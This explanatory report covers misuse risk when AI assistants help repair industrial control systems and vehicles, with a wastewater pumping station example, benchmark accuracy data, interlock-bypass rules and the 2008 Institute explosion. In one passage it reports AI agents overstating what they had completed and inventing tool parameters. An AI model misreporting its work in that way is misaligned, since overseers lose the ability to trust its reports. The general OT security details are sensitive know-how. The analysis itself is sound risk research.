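# Misuse risk in AI assistants that troubleshoot industrial control systems and vehicles

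## What is operational technology, and how is it repaired?

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. It runs waterworks, refineries, assembly lines and railways, as well as the heating and door locks of large buildings. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs an industrial process, such as water treatment or power generation. People who repair this equipment, or cars, now ask AI assistants some of their questions. Some of the information they ask for would also help someone who wanted to break the machine or run it with its protection switched off. How serious that overlap is depends on how the equipment works and what a repair involves.

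The main US reference on the subject is the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, which NIST, the federal standards institute, published in September 2023. NIST began revising it with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

### The parts of a pumping station

A small wastewater pumping station contains most of the main parts of an operational technology system. Sewage runs downhill into an underground chamber, the wet well, and pumps lift it into a higher pipe so it can flow on to the treatment works. DwyerOmega's *lift station level sensing* describes a setup in which a sensor in the well sends the water level to a controller, which starts and stops the pumps, and the readings also go to a central plant. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors according to a stored program. Some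 stations use float switches, which tip over when the water reaches them. An application note from the equipment maker SEL (2015) shows a well with four of them, marking the low-low, low, high and high-high levels.

Engineers call this arrangement a control loop. The sensor takes a measurement, the controller compares it with its target values (the set points), and an actuator, here the pump motor, changes the physical process. Then the sensor measures again. A loop like this can run for months without anyone touching it, which is necessary at remote stations.

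People interact with the control loop through an operator screen or an engineering workstation. The operator screen shows levels, alarms and pump status, and lets staff adjust set points or start a pump. The engineering workstation is a computer that authorised staff use to read and change the controller's program, so they can change the rules by which the station runs as well as its current state. NIST notes that remote sites often have a connection for diagnosis and repair from a distance, which saves technicians the drive but gives anyone else who gets into the connection the same access.

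Some of the logic exists to prevent damage. The pumps switch off when the liquid level is low because, as Emerson's *Level Measurement in Lift or Pump Stations* explains, they would otherwise run dry. This low-level stop is a simple safety interlock, a device or piece of logic that prevents a machine from running in a dangerous state. A similar interlock on a press protects the operator's hands. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically add a safety instrumented system, a separate control system used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Designers used to keep these systems physically apart from ordinary control systems. NIST reports that some modern ones communicate with the control system, and that some vendors combine both functions in one device.

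### From alarm to repair

Suppose a high-high alarm reaches the control room at night. The well is nearly full and neither pump is running.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on maintenance advice, notes that expert-written rules already detect faults well. Choosing the right inspection or repair afterwards is harder because it depends on scarce experience with the particular equipment. A technician without a colleague who has that experience turns to the manual. Lim (2026), in *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how*, describes an engineering assistant in Singapore who used to leaf through hundreds of pages to find one error code and its recommended fix.

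At the pumping station, the technician next inspects the controller's state. The high and high-high floats signal a full well, but the low-low float signals an empty one, so they can't all be right. The program is working as designed but with a false input, because it is holding the pumps off in response to the low-low signal. The most likely explanation is a stuck float or a damaged cable, which the technician can check by lifting the hatch and looking at the water. Up to this point, the technician has only gathered information and has not changed anything at the station.

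The technician then starts making changes, first taking one pump out of automatic mode and running it by hand to keep the well from overflowing. Whether the low-level stop still works in manual mode depends on the station's design. If it does not, only the person watching the water can keep the pump from running dry. The technician then replaces the float, checks that the new one stops the pump at the right level, and returns the station to automatic. The technician also records the fault and every change, so that the next person who finds an odd setting can tell whether it was intentional.

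The technician could start the pumps at once by having the controller ignore the low-low float until a spare arrives. This is a bypass, which means disabling a protective function, temporarily or permanently, with or without authorisation. Plants authorise bypasses under set conditions, and sewage rising towards the hatch might well meet them. But if nobody removes the bypass the next day, the pump stays unprotected, and the operator screen may look normal.

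Read access is the ability to see a controller's state, and write access is the ability to change it. On many controllers, a physical key controls write access. NIST advises leaving the keys of PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except while someone is programming them. Write access is more dangerous, but read access is also useful to an attacker. In joint guidance on AI in OT, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners single out network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety documentation as material that adversaries want and that stays valuable for years. A technician who pastes a controller program into a chatbot to ask why a pump will not start is sharing this kind of material.

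Repair overlaps with sabotage most clearly when it involves changing a system rather than reading data from it. NIST warns of incidents that include unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds, modified configuration settings, and interference with protection systems. Maintenance staff change thresholds and settings every week. Repair differs from sabotage in authorisation, purpose and whether anyone restores the original state, and none of these is visible in the change itself.

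### Why OT differs from office computing

Repair habits from office computing transfer badly. NIST compares the two fields at length, and several of the contrasts bear directly on maintenance.

| | Office computing | OT |
|---|---|---|
| First priority | Confidentiality and integrity of data | Human safety, then the process |
| Restarting a component | Usually acceptable | Often unacceptable |
| Software changes | Prompt, often automated | Thorough testing first; outages planned days or weeks ahead |
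| Lifetime of components | 3 to 5 years | 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer |
| Support | Many suppliers | Usually one vendor |

The first row follows from physics, because a mistaken command to a controller moves water, heat or steel, and restoring a backup does not reverse those physical changes. For security exercises, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has built a scale model of a water treatment works with real pumps, valves, tanks and PLCs. PNNL says the model can reproduce badly treated water, an overflowing tank, and operators losing track of what the plant is doing. The United States has more than 153,000 public drinking water systems, so even a rare kind of error has many places to occur.

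Much of this equipment's weak security comes from its long life. Engineers designed many industrial protocols, the languages in which controllers exchange messages, for isolated networks where every device was trusted. Plants have since connected those networks to business systems and remote access. In February 2026 CISA published guidance on why operators still use protocols that lack basic authentication, which checks who sent a message. MeriTalk reported that an attacker on such a network can impersonate a device or alter messages in transit, and that secure versions of the protocols have existed for over two decades. CISA worked with equipment manufacturers and standards bodies, and interviewed owners and operators about what leads them to secure their communications and what stops them, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners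 and Operators* (2026). Cost is one obstacle, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* describes another, the fear that the change will interrupt operations. Operators can place a protective gateway in front of old devices, but traffic beyond the gateway stays exposed.

The products often have similar gaps. A joint government guide from January 2025, available on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), lists weak authentication, insecure default passwords and limited logging as common weaknesses. Limited logging also hurts honest maintenance, since nobody can reconstruct who changed a setting or when. Some openness is deliberate, however. NIST asks for strict access control that does not hinder emergency response, because a forgotten password during an overflow can itself be dangerous.

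A controller that does not check who sent an instruction will execute any valid one, whether it comes from a technician or an intruder. The intruder still needs access to the network and knowledge of what to change, and an AI assistant can supply some of that knowledge.

A modern vehicle resembles a small control system. Sensors measure engine speed, temperature and wheel rotation. Electronic control units take the place of the PLC, and the injectors, brakes and door locks are the actuators. The dashboard serves as the operator screen, with warning lamps for alarms. A workshop tool connected to the diagnostic port can read fault codes and, with further permissions, change settings or load new software, so the port does roughly what the engineering workstation does for a pumping station. As in a plant, reading a fault code is different from writing a new setting. Some protective functions,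 such as airbags, guard the people on board, and others, such as the immobiliser, guard against theft. NIST includes transportation systems in OT, although its worked example is a railway. Unlike a plant, a car has no fence or control room around it, so the owner, the mechanic and the thief may all stand next to the same machine.

### Three kinds of assistant

A general chatbot receives only what the user types or uploads. It may give a good explanation of an error code, but it cannot see the water in the well or confirm that the user works there. It can affect the equipment only if a person acts on its answer.

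A vendor's assistant runs inside the engineering software and works from the actual project. Siemens sells one, the Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes and tests PLC code, explains unfamiliar projects and offers step-by-step troubleshooting. Siemens' *How industrial AI is reshaping automation engineering* reports that more than 100 companies in 19 countries use it. Other maintenance assistants draw on plant records. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes systems that answer questions from manuals and past work orders, or trace a fault from vibration, sound and log data. The software licence and the plant's user accounts give some evidence of who is using these assistants.

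An agent connected to live equipment can act on it. Joschka Kersting and Gesa Benndorf, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, describe one in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026), which they built for a demonstration machine that sorts coloured metal discs. The agent has four levels of access: giving advice in text, writing code, compiling the code (translating it into a form the controller can run), and deploying it to the controller. The engineer triggers the compilation and must explicitly confirm the deployment. Kersting and Benndorf have shown the system on a single plant and have yet to evaluate it quantitatively.

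Their ladder builds the distinction between reading and writing into the design, and they argue that the advisory level carries no risk of unintended changes to hardware. The software can't make such changes directly at that level, but a technician can still act on wrong advice. Their demonstration shows how such advice can go wrong. Even with a full list of signals and labels, the researchers had to tell the model where the disc magazines stood and which way the belt ran. A general chatbot usually has less information than that.

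The boundaries between these products are changing. In October 2026 the automation company Rockwell introduced FactoryTalk Conductor, which connects AI agents across engineering, operations and maintenance, according to *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories* (Lagonsin, 2026). Rockwell and the chipmaker NVIDIA then demonstrated it writing PLC code on local hardware, without sending plant data to an outside cloud. *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 as the expected commercial release. Running locally protects a plant's confidential data, but it also means that no outside AI provider can notice misuse.

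### Dual use, uplift and three kinds of harm

Knowledge or tools are dual-use if they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a technician can use the explanation of why the pumps stayed off to work out what to repair, but a saboteur can use it to identify which protection the station relies on. Nearly all knowledge about machines is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone is of little help in judging the risk of misuse.

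Uplift, a more discriminating measure, is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with other available resources, such as manuals, search engines, colleagues and the vendor's helpline. If the manual already contains the answer, the uplift may be only an hour saved. Uplift can also differ between two people who receive the same answer. A technician on site has lawful access and the right tools and may lack only the explanation, whereas an outsider with the same explanation still has to gain access.

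Deliberate sabotage and unsafe shortcuts are two of the ways harm can come about at the pumping station. A saboteur sets out to flood the site or wreck the pump, and may be an intruder or an employee with a grievance and a valid login. NIST lists both among the threats to OT. Unsafe shortcuts come from legitimate staff who mean no harm, such as a technician who bypasses the low-level stop at three in the morning and forgets to restore it.

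An assistant's mistakes can do damage even when everyone means well and follows the rules. Shyalika, Patel and Sheth (2026), in *IndustryAssetEQA*, say that maintenance assistants now in service routinely give generic explanations with little basis in the machine's own data, and give this as a reason for building a better one. Language models also hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements. For that reason, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

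These harms need different remedies. Checking who is asking may keep out an intruder, but it will let through a tired technician who wants the pumps running before morning, and it won't make the answer correct.

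## How much does AI help technicians, and how often is it wrong?

An assistant that refused every question about pumps and controllers would give no wrong answers, but the technician at the pumping station would have only the manual. The harm from refusing depends on how much these assistants now help technicians and how reliable that help is.

### What technicians use it for

Much of the help is with reading and writing. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Task Automation in Manufacturing Services* (2025), a study of technical service for production machinery, found that language models do well at translating and correcting text, summarising it, and answering questions. CX Dive, a trade outlet, also says the most immediate effect of field-service software is less paperwork, although that category includes more than AI assistants.

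Users' own accounts are scarcer, and vendors publish some of them. Jeremiah Dotson, who manages maintenance at Amfab Steel, describes one use on the website of MaintainX, which sells the assistant. To change a bandsaw blade, his team had to lock out the motor, which means cutting its power and securing the switch so nobody can restart it during the work. The assistant's first instruction was to shut off the breaker. The team already thought this was right, but Dotson says finding it in the manual "would have been pretty hard". The vendor chose this story, so it doesn't show what results are typical. Still, refusing the question would have made that job slightly less safe.

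Help that depends on sensor data is less mature. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) ranks retrieving knowledge and managing alarms as the most mature use, ahead of diagnosing faults on request. It recommends accepting automated maintenance reports only after field tests. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes an IBM agent that reads several years of work orders and alerts for chillers, the machines that cool water for large buildings, and recommends new work orders. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) says language models currently work best in control rooms as a backup assistant.

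### How much time it saves

The best available estimate is that generative AI saved workers in US installation, maintenance and repair occupations 1.5% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, or 36 minutes of a 40-hour week. It comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming), which uses a nationally representative survey asking workers who used generative AI in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. People who don't use AI count as zero, so users save more than that. VentureBeat, covering an early round of survey results, reported that one in five blue-collar workers used it regularly. If that share still held for repair workers, each user would save about three hours a week, though this combines figures from different years and groups.

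The saving has not grown, although the models have improved a great deal. It was 2.0% in late 2024 and has since ranged from 1.2% to 1.8%. The survey may be too noisy to show a trend in one group of occupations, or technicians may still be using AI for the same few tasks. The second explanation fits the wider pattern in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which uses the same survey and describes adoption as widespread but shallow. More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half.

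Consultants report much larger gains. BCG says that experienced technicians at a European rail operator became 20% more efficient within a month, and newer ones nearly 30%. But those technicians wore smart glasses that also connected them to human experts, and BCG mentions no comparison group. Better evidence exists for other jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three randomised trials with 4,867 software developers and found a 26% increase in productivity, with a standard error of 10 points. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large field experiment with Alibaba's customer service staff. There seem to be no comparable studies of people who repair machines.

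The survey figure is a poor measure of what would be lost if an assistant refused to help. An assistant that declined only controller questions would still save time on paperwork, so the loss would probably be below 1.5% of working hours. But the survey counts technicians' time and not plant downtime, and saving twenty minutes matters more during an overflow than on a report.

### Finding the fault and choosing the repair

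Nearly all the evidence on accuracy comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and not from working plants.

*DiagnosticIQ* gives a model the alarm conditions that were met and a description of the equipment, then asks it to pick the matching cause or action from a list. The 6,690 questions come from 118 expert-written rules, mostly for building equipment such as air handlers. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 29 models, scored 73.6%. A simple program that picks the option worded most like the question scored 52.7%, a fairer baseline than blind guessing. With ten options instead of four, Opus's score fell to 59.8% overall and below 35% on pumps.

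Nine engineering practitioners answered 40 of the questions without reference material and averaged 45.0%, compared with 56.0% for the models. The best practitioner scored 67.5%, at least as well as 22 of the 29 models. None of the nine had the fault-detection credentials of the people who wrote the rules, so the result compares the models with ordinary staff working without a manual, not with specialists. That may be the relevant comparison for a site without a specialist.

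In a second test, the researchers reversed the comparisons in the alarm conditions, so that "above" became "below" and the original answer no longer followed. Opus still chose the original answer 63% of the time. High and low levels at a pumping station call for opposite responses, so an assistant that recognises the general type of alarm without checking its direction could recommend the wrong one.

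Real diagnosis also takes several steps, because the technician tries something and checks the result. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) simulated an espresso machine with nine possible faults, eight sensors and four available actions. The best of 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the fault at the first attempt in 61.1% of runs, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Three smaller models with downloadable weights scored between 12.6% and 14.7%, barely better than guessing, which matters to plants that want to run a model on their own computers. Most of the commercial models found the fault after a few attempts, but that may be too many on a real machine. The experiment also suggests that inconsistent first guesses are a simple warning sign, since finding the fault took 4.85 turns on average when a model's first guesses varied widely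 from run to run, compared with 2.46 when they agreed.

Maintenance planning adds the problem of finding the right records. For *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), IBM researchers and reliability engineers wrote 141 tasks around four chillers and two air handlers, with sensor data and 11 years of work orders. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of them, as graded by another language model. GPT-4.1 is now old, so the score is mainly of historical interest. The variation between settings is more informative. In further tests, agents completed 26.7% of 15 tasks on metro-train compressors and nearly all of 42 tasks from a live deployment, so an average score is a poor guide to how an assistant will do at a particular plant. The benchmark has since grown to 467 scenarios, and *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) finds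 that failures cluster in counting across documents, combining sources and tracing how equipment is connected.

### Writing controller programs

A PLC repeats its control loop in short cycles called scans. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written programs with reference programs after every scan, on 301 tasks. Across eight models and four ways of using them, 84% of the programs compiled and 72% behaved correctly throughout. With direct prompting, 97% of GPT-5.5's programs compiled and 84% behaved correctly throughout. Models did much worse on tasks with longer reference programs. With direct prompting, they got 87% of the tasks right when the reference program had 20 lines or fewer, and 49% when it had more than 80.

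Many of the errors were temporary. Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs that ran but misbehaved. In 98 of them, the final outputs were correct, so anyone who checked only the end state would have accepted them. The most common faults were in how the program updated its outputs, in arithmetic and limits, and in timing.

A program can produce the correct outputs without making the machine do its job. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected AI-written programs to a simulated plant, with 100 tasks under 473 sets of conditions. In one example, a program tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. The order is right, but if the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the part. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5, with safety violations as a share of the cases that ran.

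| Difficulty | Moving equipment: task done | Moving equipment: safety rule broken | Handling parts: task done | Handling parts: safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (one function) | 73% | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Medium (several functions of one job) | 76% | 7% | 93% | 2% |
| Hard (separate jobs sharing equipment) | 16% | 65% | 28% | 32% |

Of the GPT-5.5 cases whose programs passed a basic check of format and connections, 37% still failed the task or broke a safety rule.

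Automatic checking helps only partly. Chen and colleagues raised the share of correct programs from 75% to 83% by generating five candidates, repairing those that did not compile, and choosing among them using tests the model had written beforehand. In the simulated plant, four existing workflows that generate and verify programs brought no consistent gain. One produced a program that waited for the receiving device to confirm it had the part before releasing it, but the device could confirm only after the release. The machine stood still, yet the program had passed the workflow's own checks because they contained the same mistake.

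These rates probably understate how much a good tool can help an engineer. In the direct tests, models had one attempt and no feedback. GPT-5.5 dates from the spring of 2026, and Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulation with physical equipment. The test conditions are closer to those of a technician who copies a model's first answer into a controller.

AI does better at small edits, which are more typical of maintenance. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (Fares, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, changed values in robot programs with more than 99% accuracy. It correctly reversed a movement routine in only 77% to 84% of cases, depending on the language of the request.

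### Why a plausible error costs more at a plant

Patel and colleagues found that agents made up parameters when calling a software tool, and an analysis of 881 runs found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. In about 10% of cases, agents failed to ask for clarification when they needed it. Allowing them to ask raised one model's completion rate from 59% to 66%, which suggests that letting an assistant ask the technician a short question is one of the easier improvements.

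Other errors come from missing context. Two pumps of the same type can differ in manufacturer, age, mounting and sensors, so advice that is right for one may be wrong for the other. *DiagnosticIQ* found that accuracy fell by 8.6% to 10.2% when the equipment description was removed from the questions. Models also need information about the site. Kersting and Benndorf, for example, had to tell their model which way the conveyor belt ran.

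A developer of office software can usually run a wrong suggestion in a test copy, see it fail and undo it, but many plants have no test copy. McCabe and colleagues point out that acting on wrong information may damage the machine and make the repair harder, even if someone later finds the right diagnosis. If the assistant at the pumping station attributes the fault to the motor instead of the float, the technician may dismantle a working pump while the well keeps filling. If it dismisses a true low-level reading as a sensor fault, the technician may override the stop and run the pump dry. Both answers would sound reasonable, and a tired technician at night has little besides the actual water level to check them against.

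### What technicians give away by asking

AI assistants give better answers when they have more context, so technicians have a reason to share as much as they can, including the logic and network diagrams that attackers look for. Some of the files contain passwords. With a cloud service, the material leaves the plant, and what happens to it then depends on the provider's terms and who can get into the user's account. An assistant connected to manuals and work orders gathers even more information in one place.

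A plant can easily change leaked passwords once somebody notices the leak, but it can't easily change its layout. Known weaknesses in its equipment may also stay unfixed, because plants often delay or skip software updates, as Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) note in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*. Fares writes that automation companies can't share plant data openly because their customers keep it private, so a pasted program may expose a customer's information as well as the company's own.

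There appears to be no public data on how often technicians paste such material or whether attackers have ever used it, so the concern rests on what the files contain. Part of the risk is easy to avoid, because troubleshooting requires the pump type and sensor layout but not the site's name or passwords.

### Who depends on the help

Small utilities with few specialists seem likely to benefit most from AI help, but there is no direct evidence about them. The nearest evidence is about small and medium-sized manufacturers, which, according to Fares, lack the staff to prepare training data, the computing resources and the expertise to build their own industrial models, while a company like Siemens has already built one. A small operator without a vendor's assistant has to use a general chatbot, so refusals by general chatbots would probably affect small sites most.

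The *DiagnosticIQ* comparison suggests that AI could help a site with no specialist. None of the nine practitioners found the right answer to 12 of the 40 questions, and frontier models answered 10 of those 12 correctly. BCG also reported larger gains for newer technicians, though that evidence may be weak. But a site with no specialist would have no one qualified to notice when the assistant reads an alarm as the opposite of what it means.

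## When is it legitimate to bypass a safety interlock?

At the pumping station, a faulty float kept the pumps off while the well filled, and the technician could have restarted them by making the controller ignore the float. A saboteur would also ask an assistant for help disabling a protective device, but plants bypass these devices regularly, and industrial standards set out when they may. The request alone therefore reveals little about the person's motives. Knowing the motives would also do little to show whether the bypass is safe, because a bypass can kill people even when everyone involved is only trying to get the plant running.

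### Why maintenance sometimes needs a bypass

Plants have always needed to bypass safety instrumented systems at times, as Elliott writes in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric. These times include start-up, testing, and the repair or replacement of faulty instruments.

Testing is the simplest case. To check that a high-level sensor still works, a technician has to see it respond to a high level. If that sensor can trip the plant (stop it automatically), a successful test will do so unless someone has bypassed that one function first. Start-up can also require a bypass. An interlock that stops a pump when no liquid is flowing makes sense in normal running, but there is never any flow before the pump starts, so the interlock would prevent it from starting.

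A guard often gets in the way when someone is fixing a jammed machine. Troubleshooting, adjustment and repair usually require someone to watch the machine move, according to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey report that Germany's statutory accident insurers published in February 2024. Manufacturers can provide a special operating mode that makes this safe. If they don't, or if the mode doesn't suit the job, workers have a reason to defeat the guard. An earlier project by the same insurers found that some maintenance could not begin until someone had bypassed a protective device (DGUV, 2006).

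The alternative to a bypass is to stop the machine. In *The SIS Just Broke! What Now?*, Roche and Summers call this the safest response when a safety system fails, and warn that continuing to run with a known defect can raise the risk above what the company tolerates. But stopping doesn't help when a fault appears only while the machine is running.

### The rules

Three sets of rules bear on the question, and they cover different situations.

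IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process industries such as chemicals and oil refining, deals with bypasses most directly. Its second edition, which Elliott quotes at length, allows a plant to keep running with part of its safety system bypassed only if a hazards analysis has found that substitute measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and how long it may last. The plant must also protect the means of bypassing against unauthorised use.

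ISO 14119 covers interlocks on machine guards, such as the door of a press, and is written mainly for the people who design and select them. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the final draft of the current edition, defines defeating an interlock as a foreseeable action that disables it, so that someone uses the machine in a way its designer did not intend or without the necessary protection. An annex covers why people defeat interlocks. The standard thus treats defeat as something designers should expect and make less attractive. It does not cover permits to bypass an interlock.

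The US lockout/tagout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, applies to servicing and maintenance during which a machine might start unexpectedly or release stored energy, for example from a compressed spring, as OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* states. Employers must have written procedures, train their staff and inspect the arrangements at least once a year. Reliamag's *Lockout/Tagout Reference* notes that the requirement for written procedures draws the most citations year after year. Lockout removes the machine's energy but leaves its safeguards in place, so it usually removes the reason for a bypass when the job can be done with the machine de-energized.

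### What an authorised bypass looks like

Companies turn these rules into a permit. Mosaic, for example, requires an *EHSS North America Business Critical EHS Device Bypass Permit* before any employee may run equipment with a safety device out of service. The permit lasts at most seven days, after which the site needs a new one, and a matrix sets out who has to approve it. The oil company Chevron requires authorising signatures and a stated period, and allows staff to bypass only the minimum number of protections at once. It also prohibits bypassing critical protections to maintain production during a process upset, when the temptation is greatest and the protection is most likely to be needed.

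The risk assessment must establish what the device protects against and whether it is faulty. If a level sensor has tripped because the tank is full, a bypass removes the protection just when it is needed. The assessment also determines the substitute protection, such as a second sensor or a person who watches the level and can stop the pump. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018), guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, asks plants to check that any substitute device works before they rely on it. A person acting as the substitute needs clear instructions on what to do when an alarm sounds.

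Requiring a signature helps only if the approver thinks carefully before signing. AIChE warns that time pressure can push approvers into a "seems OK to proceed" mindset, and advises against combining a bypass with other unusual changes to the process. Conditions can also change after the approver has signed. CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, a later version from the institute's process safety centre, says plants should reassess bypasses that run for many hours. It also recommends start-up bypasses that end automatically after a set period, so that no one has to remember to remove them.

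Otherwise, somebody has to restore the protection and show that it works. The first edition of the standard, IEC (2003), requires staff to return all bypasses to normal after validating a safety system and before the hazard is present. It also calls for procedures to revalidate the system after a fault. At the pumping station, this means lowering the new float and watching the pump stop, because removing the bypass alone would not show that the float works.

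### How often workers defeat safeguards

Most safeguards are defeated without anything like this behind the decision. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) note in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* that there were no reliable estimates of how common the practice was before 2006. Their project for the German insurers drew on about 1,000 safety experts. According to DGUV's summary, protective devices were bypassed, permanently or temporarily, on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines.

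The newer survey ran from 2020 to 2022 and had 839 respondents, almost 70% of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that workers defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily for particular tasks and 10% permanently. Permanent defeat is more dangerous because it also endangers people who don't know about it. When asked when workers defeat safeguards most often, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52.1% named setup and adjustment, and 51.1% named repair. These are also the jobs people consult an AI assistant about.

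The 37% in the first survey and the 27% in the second are not directly comparable. The later report describes the 2006 figure as a share of safeguards on metalworking machines, not of all machines, and its own estimate for wood and metal companies is 39.6%. Both surveys also rely on experts' estimates rather than inspections, and the insurers recruited the later sample partly through trade fairs and social media. Still, 57.3% of respondents thought the practice had declined over ten years, and only 18.5% thought it had grown.

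Managers often know. Just over half of respondents (50.7%) said a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard, and 21.3% had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat one. The survey compares companies by whether superiors tolerate it:

| | Tolerated, at least sometimes | Not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
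| Accident rate | 36.8% | 17.9% |

The accident rate here seems to be the share of respondents who knew of at least one accident from a defeated safeguard, not injuries per worker. Tolerating bypasses probably causes accidents, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect, because superiors can learn of a bypass from an accident. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from defeated safeguards, some of them fatal.

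Given these numbers, a person who asks how to get past a guard is far more likely to be a worker in a hurry than a saboteur, although attackers have also targeted safety systems, as in 2017. But it doesn't follow that the assistant should give the worker the answer.

### The explosion at Institute, West Virginia

On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in the town of Institute. *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), the US Chemical Safety Board's report, reconstructs the decisions that led to the explosion.

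The vessel was designed to break down leftover pesticide in waste solvent, a reaction that gives off heat. This was safe as long as the waste flowed into a large volume of hot, clean solvent, where the pesticide broke down quickly and could not build up. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the vessel's contents were hot enough and circulating.

The heater, however, fell slightly short of the required temperature, as more than one operator told CSB. Some operators had therefore become used to bypassing the temperature interlock and starting the feed a few degrees early, since the reaction would supply the missing heat. This had worked before only because the vessel already held plenty of solvent that was nearly hot enough. The written procedure warned of a runaway reaction if pesticide built up in the vessel before it was properly heated, but many operators said they did not rely on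 the procedure. The team that analysed the unit's hazards in 2005 assumed that the interlocks stayed active and that operators followed the procedures. It noticed that operators could make unauthorised changes to the old control system, but recommended nothing to stop them. Supervisors commonly left their accounts logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome protections during start-up.

In August 2008 the staff were restarting the unit after a long outage, with a new vessel and a new control system they had not fully checked. Management had set no deadline, but stocks of the pesticide were running low. Many people were working 60 to 70 hours a week, though the Chemical Safety Board could not determine whether fatigue contributed.

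The first warning came from the centrifuges, which separate pesticide crystals from liquid. They kept tripping, and when operators opened one they found no crystals. The trips had two separate causes. A bad relay tripped the centrifuges whenever both ran together, even though nothing in the process called for a trip. The high-level trips were genuine, because faulty equipment upstream had upset the solvent mixture, so the pesticide stayed dissolved and moved on towards the vessel. The operators believed the two problems were linked, bypassed the high-level trip and ran the centrifuges by hand. They concluded that the unit wasn't making any pesticide yet. Laboratory results from four samples showed that it was, but the staff did not review them. CSB found that operators and technical staff "did not troubleshoot" the missing crystals.

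At about four in the morning on 28 August, an operator began feeding waste into the nearly empty, unheated vessel. The temperature interlock was in bypass, and the system's programmers had left the circulation interlock in bypass too. The waste contained almost twice the normal concentration of pesticide. Nobody told the next shift that the feed was running. That evening, heat from the reaction started to raise the temperature in the vessel. The operator took the rise as a sign that the heater was working, but a closed valve had cut off its steam.

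When the pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m., the operator suspected a blocked vent and sent two colleagues to look. Minutes later the vessel exploded, and one of them died at the scene and the other 41 days later. The county's emergency director advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors for over three hours. Debris hit the shield around a nearby tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, but the tank held.

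Within a week, federal agents had concluded that no crime was involved. CSB blames poor training, broken equipment and an inadequate check before start-up as well as the bypasses, but it calls the two interlocks on the feed valve the most important layer of protection against this accident. None of the conditions for an authorised bypass held. No one had assessed the risk of running without the interlocks, and the staff skipped the sampling that might have served as a partial substitute. A permit would have required someone to write down why the temperature interlock needed bypassing. The reason was that the heater didn't heat enough, which was a maintenance problem.

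### Finding the cause or silencing the trip

Suppose the operators had been able to ask an assistant about the centrifuges. If they had asked how to get past the high-level trip, a correct answer would have helped them do what they did. If they had asked why the level kept rising when there were no crystals, a good answer would have raised the possibility that the pesticide was still dissolved and advised them to check the laboratory results. That answer would have been safer and better for production, since the unit could not make a saleable product until someone corrected the solvent mixture.

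This is one case seen with hindsight, and there appear to be no data on how often finding the cause makes a bypass unnecessary. But there are good reasons to expect that it usually does. An interlock may trip because the process is in a dangerous state, because a sensor or its wiring has failed, or because the design doesn't suit the way the plant runs. Correcting the process or replacing the sensor lets the machine restart with its protection intact. A design problem takes longer to fix, and IEC requires authorisation and an analysis of the effect on safety before anyone modifies the safety system. IEC also requires plants to analyse the causes of both false and real trips, so an assistant that helps find the cause is helping with work the plant already has to do.

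Diagnosis is dual-use because explaining why an interlock tripped also reveals what it monitors. The assistant may also mistake a genuine trip for a sensor fault, so it should ask the technician to check the actual level, temperature or position independently before calling the sensor faulty.

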